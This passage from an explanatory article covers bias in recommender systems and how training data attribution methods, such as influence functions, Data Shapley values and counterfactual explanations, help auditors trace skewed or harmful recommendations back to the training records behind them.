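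Some influential settings are easy to miss. A recommender based on similar users may recommend a book only if a minimum number of those users have rated it. On Book-Crossing, raising this minimum from one to two changed the popularity lift from −18% to +67%, because often only one similar user has rated an obscure book. The predictions also became more accurate, so an engineer might choose the higher minimum without noticing its effect on obscure books. Cornac doesn't let its users change this setting.

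Another setting determines whether the recommender also learns from people with opposite tastes. In the synthetic data where everyone tended to dislike popular books, including these people raised the popularity lift from −36% to +187%. The program treated their dislike of a book as evidence that the user would like it. Since nearly everyone disliked the bestsellers, it recommended them widely.

In *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, the published version of these experiments, Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2025) therefore urge researchers to report both the settings and the properties of the data. In a separate audit of Booklens, a recommender in use at Danish public libraries, Daniil found that it strongly favoured popular books and under-represented authors of less popular nationalities. Changing the settings could reduce this skew, but some remained in every configuration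 tested, so the settings are unlikely to be the only cause. The design shared by all the configurations could still contribute.

### Relating outcomes to features of the data

Researchers can also create many datasets, train models on each and use regression to estimate which features of the data are associated with better or worse results. Deldjoo, Bellogin and Di Noia (2021), in *Explaining Recommender Systems Fairness and Accuracy through the Lens of Data Characteristics*, drew 600 random samples of users and items from each of three datasets. They ran 13 models on all 1,800 samples and analysed the ten models that gave usable results.

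For each model, they fitted an equation of this form:

outcome = constant + θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + … + error.

The features were properties of the table of ratings, such as the number of users per item, the number of ratings per user and how unequal the items' popularity was. The outcome was either the model's accuracy or the gap in accuracy between two groups of users. The groups were women and men in the two MovieLens datasets, and users under 25 and older users in Book-Crossing. The next table gives the range of R² across the ten models, where R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the equation accounts for.

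| Data | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | 73–88% | 23–33% |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 71–93% | 26–44% |
| Book-Crossing | 5–72% | 0.5–8% |

The features accounted for most of the variation in accuracy on MovieLens, but much less of the variation in fairness. On Book-Crossing, they accounted for almost none of the variation in fairness. The data may still have a large effect on fairness, because these features describe the ratings table as a whole, and none of them measures whether women's ratings are fewer or less reliable than men's. A gap between two groups also contains more random noise than an overall average, especially in a small sample, and no equation can predict that noise.

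A high R² doesn't identify a cause either, because features of the data tend to change together. A sample with more ratings per user usually has a fuller table too. When Deldjoo and colleagues removed ratings per user from the equation for one model, the fullness of the table became an important factor instead. Before the main analysis, they dropped the features that overlapped most, but a regression can't fully separate the effects of features that rarely vary independently.

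The choice of features also depends on what the service recommends. Dietz, Sánchez and Bellogín (2023) applied the method to recommendations of places to visit, where the season, the location and whether the user is a local or a tourist matter more than they do for films. An auditor who leaves these features out of the regression might attribute their effects to something else. Regression is therefore most useful for choosing what to test next. For example, if a gap between groups grows as items' popularity becomes more unequal, an auditor can change only that inequality and retrain the recommender.

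### Is bias "a data problem"?

Many people in machine learning regard bias mainly as a fault in the data. This view is plausible because most recommenders have no rule about women or obscure films, so any difference in treatment must depend on something in the data. Even the mechanism that Lin and colleagues found, in which a model's strongest layer encodes popularity, depends on a skew in the data.

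In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the conclusion that engineers should concentrate on the data. She argues that real data is always messy and that nobody can anticipate every feature that might cause harm. Choices about the model also affect people differently. Hooker points out that how long a model is trained and whether it uses differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model reveals about any individual, can both change how accurate it is for groups with few records.

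*Bias in the Machine* summarises Hooker's argument that to repair data, engineers must know in advance which sensitive attributes are connected with the harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. A service rarely has both. Ekstrand and Kluver could identify the author's gender for only about a third of the Goodreads books, so nobody could fully rebalance that data by gender. Even with complete labels, a model may use proxies for the sensitive attributes.

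*On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* argues, as Hooker does, that data is only one factor. It says a perfectly balanced dataset is often unobtainable because records reflect an unequal society, so changing the model may be more practical. But engineers who build fairness into a model's training must still choose a definition of fairness first, and the common definitions can't all be satisfied at once.

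The experiments support Hooker's claim that design choices matter, and they show that changing the data can also have large effects. They can't split the bias into a share caused by data and a share caused by design, because the effect of one often depends on the other. Suppose the music service could use either of two models with either its original log or a corrected one. This table gives invented figures for women's share of the recommendations, and the service's goal is 40%.

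| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Original log | 20% | 30% |
| Corrected log | 38% | 40% |

The service now uses model P with the original log. If it corrects the log first, women's share rises by 18 points, and switching to model Q then adds 2. If it switches models first, the share rises by 10 points, and correcting the log adds another 10. The data accounts for 90% of the improvement in one order and 50% in the other, so no single figure describes how much of the bias comes from the data. An auditor can still report that correcting the log with model P caused women's share to rise from 20% to 38%, and the company can compare the cost of correcting the log with the cost of switching to model Q.

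Such a finding also doesn't determine who is responsible. A company can't reasonably blame the data alone if it knows its log is skewed and chooses the model that amplifies the skew.

Tests of data and models also don't cover what people do with the output. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is (… and what it is not)* (2021) discusses research on judges in Kentucky, who were more likely to override a program's recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was black than when the defendant was white. Recruiters on a job portal could similarly skip more women than men on a balanced list of candidates, and retraining the recommender on better data wouldn't change whom they call.

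## Tracing a recommendation back to training records

Retraining on a corrected log can show that the log caused a skew, but not which of its millions of records were responsible. *Scalable Data Debugging for Neighborhood-based Recommendation with Data Shapley Values* (Kersbergen, Sprangers and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Bol, a large European online shop, where adult products were recommended on pages for children's toys. Some customers had viewed both kinds of product in one visit, and the recommender had learned the connection. Engineers hurriedly added a filter, then searched the browsing data by hand for the visits responsible and removed them.

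*Training data attribution* could shorten such a search. The term covers methods that estimate how much particular training records contributed to a model's output. Suppose that an adult product appears on a toy's page whenever the log contains at least one session connecting the two, and that two sessions, A and B, do so. Three families of method would describe these sessions differently:

| Method | Question | Answer for A and B |
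|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | What changes if engineers remove this record? | Nothing, because the other session still connects the products |
| Data Shapley values | What does this record contribute on average, across all subsets of the data? | Each session accounts for half the harm |
| Counterfactual explanations | What is the smallest set of past actions whose removal changes the recommendation? | A and B together |

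An auditor who removed the sessions only one at a time would wrongly clear both of them.

### The influence formula

Removing every record in turn and retraining would take far too long. An *influence function* estimates the result from the model that engineers have already trained. In *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2018) give this formula for recommenders:

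change in a prediction after removing a record ≈ (1/n) × ∇g × H⁻¹ × ∇L.

- **n** is the number of training records, so 1/n is the weight of one record in the average error.
- **∇L** shows how the model's error on the record changes as each parameter, or number inside the model, changes. It is large when the model fits the record badly.
- **H**, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the average error over all records curves as the parameters move. Multiplying ∇L by its inverse, H⁻¹, and by 1/n gives the estimated shift in the parameters.
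- **∇g** shows how much the prediction changes when each parameter changes.

Take a model that predicts the mean of the ratings 5, 5, 5 and 1, which is 4. Its only parameter is the mean itself. The squared error on the 1 is (4 − 1)², so ∇L is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6. Squared error has a curvature of 2, so H is 2. The prediction equals the parameter, so ∇g is 1. The estimated effect of removing the 1 is

1/4 × 1 × 1/2 × 6 = 0.75.

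The mean of the remaining ratings is 5, so the true effect is 1.0. The estimate is too low because it extrapolates linearly from the effect of slightly reducing the record's weight, while each further equal reduction has a larger effect. Halving the weight of the 1 raises the mean from 4 to 4.43, and removing the other half raises it to 5. The error shrinks as the data grows. With 99 fives and a single 1, the estimate is 0.0396 and the true effect is 0.04.

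Auditors also need to check what a positive score means. Cheng and colleagues' 2018 formula gives the change in the prediction after a record is removed, which is +0.75 here. Their later work reverses the sign, so a positive influence means that the record raised the prediction. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), the score measures the effect on the error for a test case, and a positive value marks a harmful record.

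### Why the effects of single records don't add up

Most data faults involve many records, and adding up the records' individual scores can underestimate the effect of removing them together. With the ratings 5, 5, 1 and 1, the mean is 3, and the formula estimates that removing either 1 would raise it by 0.5, for a sum of 1.0. Removing both raises the mean to 5, an increase of 2.0. Exact retraining also gives too low a sum, because removing one 1 raises the mean by 0.67, and twice that is 1.33. Both sums are too low because each 1 has a larger effect once the other is gone.

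The sum can also be too high. As Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, adding two near-duplicate records can have roughly the same effect as adding one, so the sum counts the overlap twice. They add a term for each pair of records, which is positive when both records push the model in similar directions. For six combinations of dataset and model, they removed groups of similar records and retrained the model. The ordinary sum ranked the groups' effects well in some cases and hardly better than chance in others. The new term improved the rank correlation with the true effects in every case, by up to 0.67.

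This correction accounts for curvature in an outcome such as test-set error, but still uses the simple estimate of how far the parameters move. It would therefore not correct the error in the example of the two 1s, where the outcome is the parameter itself.

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (Tsai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits a prediction into contributions from each training record, which add up to the prediction. Each contribution depends on how sensitive the model's error is to that record and how similar the record is to the case in question. The contributions show how the trained model arrives at its score, but not what the score would be without a given record. In matrix factorisation, the same prediction can be split in two valid ways, by similar users or by similar items, so a record has no unique contribution.

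### Fast influence estimates for matrix factorisation

The Hessian, H, makes influence functions slow to compute. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users and 3,706 films after light filtering. If each user and film has an embedding of 64 numbers, the model has 623,744 parameters and H has about 389 billion entries. A standard shortcut avoids writing H out in full, but it still took 3 to 37 minutes per prediction in tests by Cheng, Shen and colleagues. Their 2019 paper, *Incorporating Interpretability into Latent Factor Models via Fast Influence Analysis*, describes a faster method.

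Matrix factorisation predicts a rating from only two embeddings, the user's and the film's, so their method, Fast Influence Analysis, treats all other embeddings as fixed and uses only the ratings by that user or of that film, typically a few hundred. With 64 numbers per embedding, H shrinks to 128 rows and 128 columns. The method took at most 1.6 seconds per prediction and was 135 to 2,411 times faster than the shortcut.

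To check its accuracy, the researchers chose 100 predictions at random from each dataset. For each one, they removed the rating with the largest estimated influence, retrained the model several times and averaged the results.

| Model | Correlation with retraining, Yelp | Correlation with retraining, MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.92 | 0.84 |

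Neural collaborative filtering replaces the dot product with a small neural network. The estimates are less accurate for this model, partly because the fast version ignores how a record changes the network that all users share.

These figures cover only the strongest record for each prediction. The researchers left out weaker records because random variation between retraining runs could hide their effects. The chosen records had large effects in both directions, so a method that got only the direction right would still show a fairly high correlation. The test therefore supports using the method to find the most influential rating, but provides less evidence that it ranks the others correctly.

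In one example, the model predicted that a user with 53 ratings would give *The Lion King* 4.04 stars. The most influential rating was a 3 for the animated film *A Close Shave*, which lowered the prediction by 0.036. A 5 for *Dumbo* raised it by 0.022. The connections are plausible, but even the most influential rating had a tiny effect, so an auditor tracing a large error would usually need to look for a group of ratings.

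### Finding harmful sessions in a shop's data

Influence functions measure a record's effect when all the others are present, so they miss sessions A and B. A *Data Shapley value* also includes the record's effect when others are absent. The idea comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members. For each subset of the remaining data, the auditor subtracts the model's score without the record from its score with the record. The auditor averages these differences within each size of subset, then across the sizes.

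A toy page scores 0 if it is harmless and −1 if it includes an adult product. Adding session A to an empty log lowers the score by 1, and adding it to a log that already contains session B changes nothing. Session A's value is the average of these two changes, ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5, and session B has the same value.

Kersbergen, who works at Bol, and four other researchers used these values to look for faults that are hard to anticipate. Their examples include dangerous products, poor product descriptions, manipulated rankings, bots that collect prices, and visits in which one person shops for several people. Computing a Data Shapley value requires only a measure of how well the recommender works, so nobody has to specify the fault in advance, as they would for a validation rule.

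The difficulty is the number of subsets, which exceeds a billion with only 30 sessions. The usual solution is to put the sessions in random order, add them one at a time, record each change in the score, and average each session's changes over many orders. But this normally requires retraining the model after every addition.

Bol's recommender allows a shortcut because it is a *nearest-neighbour* model, which finds the k past sessions most similar to the customer's current one and recommends products from them. Past sessions can't affect the result if they share no products with the current one or aren't similar enough to enter the top k. The researchers' algorithm, KMC-Shapley, skips both kinds. In their illustration with eight past sessions and k = 2, it needs three calculations instead of eight.

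On a sample of 250,000 clicks, the full set of improvements made the calculation 1,383 to 4,105 times faster, depending on k. One pass through 10.4 million clicks took 136 seconds on an eight-core laptop processor. Reliable values required 1,420 to 2,481 passes on the smaller datasets the researchers used for their removal tests, and the largest of those datasets took under ten hours. If the 10.4 million clicks needed as many passes, the calculation would take two to four days.

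### What happened when the researchers removed sessions

The removal tests used three sets of clicks from Bol and two public datasets, one on music listening and one on grocery shopping. The researchers removed up to 25% of the training sessions and measured accuracy on separate test data. Their measure, MRR@20, gives a recommendation list 1 point if the product the customer clicked next comes first, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if third, and so on, with no points if it isn't in the top 20.

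Removing the sessions with the highest Data Shapley values lowered accuracy by up to 0.06, more than removing sessions by any other method. Removing those with negative values improved accuracy more than the alternatives did, but by only about 0.015 at most. Scores based on removing one session at a time gave less consistent improvements, and random removal made little difference. Deleting the longest sessions, which might come from bots, improved accuracy slightly until about 5% of the data had been removed, then lowered it.

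The researchers also examined the low-value sessions. One included a foldable laundry basket that its seller had advertised as a baby bath and that reviewers called dangerous for children. Another consisted of pencils with blurred or unidentifiable pictures, and a third had 83 clicks on wooden toys for children of very different ages. One account in the purchase histories had bought over a hundred PlayStation controllers, probably to resell them.

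These examples show that the values can help people find real problems, but not how often they do. Kersbergen and colleagues show three of the ten lowest-scoring sessions and don't report how many randomly chosen sessions have similar faults. A low-value session also isn't always an error. The 83 clicks could come from a nursery buying toys for all its children, in which case the record would be correct but wouldn't help predict other people's clicks.

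The reverse can also happen. If many customers in the validation data click on the dangerous laundry basket, sessions that help predict those clicks will get high values. To search for a particular harm, an auditor has to include it in the score. Bol tried this with sustainability, using

score = 0.8 × MRR@21 + 0.2 × share of recommended items that are sustainable.

After the researchers removed the 5% of sessions with the lowest values, both accuracy and the share of sustainable items rose. Auditors could replace the sustainability term with a penalty for unsafe products, if those products were labelled.

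KMC-Shapley works only for nearest-neighbour models on sparse data. The researchers leave open whether values from such a model can replace values from a neural one. They also have no efficient way yet to update the values as new clicks arrive, and they warn that the values are unstable when the validation set is too small.

### The smallest set of past actions

*Explaining Recommendation Fairness from a User/Item Perspective* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Ghazimatin and colleagues that finds the smallest set of a user's past actions, such as ratings and purchases, whose removal would change the recommendation. A user who wants to know why a film was ranked first may find this set more helpful than hundreds of small scores.

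Here is an invented case in which three past actions account for the scores of the recommended film and the runner-up:

| Past action | Recommended film | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rated film A | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rated film B | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Rated film C | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The rating of film C contributes most to the recommended film's score, but removing it leaves that film ahead, 0.45 to 0.10. Removing only the rating of A or only that of B doesn't change the order either. Removing both puts the runner-up ahead, 0.60 to 0.55, so these two ratings are the counterfactual explanation. The rating with the most influence on a score therefore need not be one that decided the recommendation.

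A small set of the user's own actions is easy to understand and test, but it leaves out other users' records. If the fault lies in other users' ratings of the recommended film, searching this user's history can't find it.

### Interactions behind a gap between groups

The same approach can help explain why one group gets worse recommendations. In *GNNUERS*, Medda, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) study recommenders based on *graph neural networks*, which represent the log as a network that links each user to the items they interacted with. Their program searches for links whose deletion would narrow the gap in recommendation quality between two groups, such as women and men. It minimises both the gap and the number of deleted links, because deleting half the log would explain very little.

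In tests on four datasets and three recommenders, such sets of links could systematically explain the unfairness. Company engineers could then check what the links have in common, such as whether most involve very active users or popular items.

The program identifies interactions that matter as input data, because it leaves the trained model unchanged and deletes links only from the network the model uses to make recommendations. Retraining the model without those interactions could produce a different result. The gap can also narrow because recommendations get worse for the better-served group. If deleting links lowers the share of hidden plays found from 30% to 25% for men and leaves it at 24% for women, the gap nearly disappears, but women are no better off.

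Li and colleagues instead add interactions, because they worry that deleting a user or an item would break the relationships a recommender depends on. They fill in a user's missing ratings with predictions and estimate how fairness would change. This finds users and items connected with unfairness, but the evidence comes from predicted ratings rather than real ones. Their measure of fairness between items also needs care, because it gives a perfect score when a user's predicted ratings are the same for every item, which would make personalised ranking impossible.

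### What "Why am I seeing this?" leaves out

Many services offer a notice explaining why a post or an advertisement appeared. It typically names a topic, an account the user follows or a general characteristic such as age or location, but seldom the training records behind the recommendation. "You are interested in fitness" could correctly describe an input to the model even if the model learned what fitness fans like from bots.

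An explanation may come from outside the model. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier method that looks for items that often occur together in people's histories and uses them to explain a recommendation after it has been made. The connection between the items can be real even if the model didn't use it to calculate the recommendation.

Even an explanation based on influence can be selective. Cheng and colleagues suggest showing engineers the ratings with the largest effects in either direction, but say users might see only those that raised the prediction. In the *Lion King* example, the user would see the 5 for *Dumbo* but not the 3 for *A Close Shave*, although the 3 had more influence. This makes sense for someone asking why a film was recommended, but it would hide a mistaken low rating that keeps a film off the list.

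More detailed notices would raise a privacy problem, because the records that most influenced a recommendation often belong to other people. A Bol customer has no right to see the browsing session that connected a toy with an adult product. Auditors with access to the log are better placed to examine that session.

### How reliable the scores are in deep models

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Engineers often stop training earlier, and deep networks can have many solutions, so the matrix H may not have a usable inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi cite studies by Basu and colleagues and by Bae and colleagues which found that influence estimates for neural networks differed from the results of retraining.

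The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a constant to H so that the calculation works. The choice of constant affects the estimate. In the example with four ratings, raising H from 2 to 3 would lower it from 0.75 to 0.5. An auditor should ask how much damping a company used and whether the same records rank highest with a different amount.

The method in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids approximating H. It goes back through the training run step by step and calculates exactly how a small change in each record's weight would have affected the final output. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random sets of records, retraining, and comparing the predicted errors with the actual ones. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, it was 0.97,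 while existing methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC still assumes that the effects of removing data grow linearly, so its accuracy falls when more of the data is removed, for example 20%. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the weights have smooth effects, so engineers may have to modify theirs. Each prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining 1,000 recommendations separately would take as much as several thousand training runs.

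*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by measuring combinations of predictions. If many suspicious recommendations depend on similar records, a few well-chosen combinations reveal most of the pattern. The paper introduces two algorithms, MAGE, which estimates influence scores, and SPELL, which predicts the effects of removing data. Both beat the available alternatives on an image classifier and a small language model. These results are promising for recommenders based on deep networks, but neither this study nor the one on MAGIC tested a recommender, so it is not yet known how well the methods work there.

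Two models trained on the same log can differ because training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the data. MAGIC keeps these choices fixed and estimates how one specific model would have turned out with different data, which is a narrower question than most methods address. This is useful for investigating a complaint about a recommendation that a particular model made. But a company deciding whether to delete records from all future training needs the average effect over many runs.

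Accurate scores may still not help people find faults they don't already suspect. Cheng and colleagues illustrated their explanations with a case study, and Kersbergen and colleagues themselves inspected sessions, but neither team tested whether people find more faults with the scores than without them. An auditor can test this on a small scale by mixing 100 low-value sessions with 100 random ones and asking reviewers who don't know which is which to mark the faults. If they mark 40 of the low-value sessions and 10 of the random ones, searching by score finds about four times as many faulty sessions as searching at random, but if they mark 12 and 10, the scores add little.

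### From a high score to a finding

A high score is a reason to investigate a record because, according to the method, the model's output depends noticeably on it. The record may still be correct, like an honest rating from someone with unusual taste. A low score doesn't rule out a problem with a record, because other records may have the same effect.

Retraining can turn the suspicion into evidence. Suppose attribution flags 500 sessions as the reason that adult products appear on toy pages. The auditor should decide in advance what to measure and how many sessions to remove, then ask the company to train the model ten times on each of three versions of the log, with random removal as a control, as in the previous section:

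| Version of the log | Toy pages with an adult product, invented results |
|---|---|
| Complete | 11–13% |
| Without 500 random sessions of similar length and with similarly popular products | 11–13% |
| Without the 500 flagged sessions | 1–2% |

The auditor should measure the result on toy pages that weren't used to choose the sessions, since a method can find records that matter only for the cases it examined. With these results, the auditor could report that the flagged sessions caused most of the problem in this model. Someone still has to inspect the sessions to determine whether they are faulty.

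Tracing a single recommendation requires even more care. If a film appears in a user's top ten in 12 of 20 training runs on the complete log and in 10 of 20 runs without the flagged ratings, chance could easily explain the difference. A fall to 1 in 20 would be strong evidence that the flagged ratings contributed to the recommendation.

If the recommendation still appears after the flagged records are removed, the auditor should try removing a larger group before ruling those records out. At Bol, deleting all but one of the sessions that connected a toy with an adult product might have left the recommendation in place.
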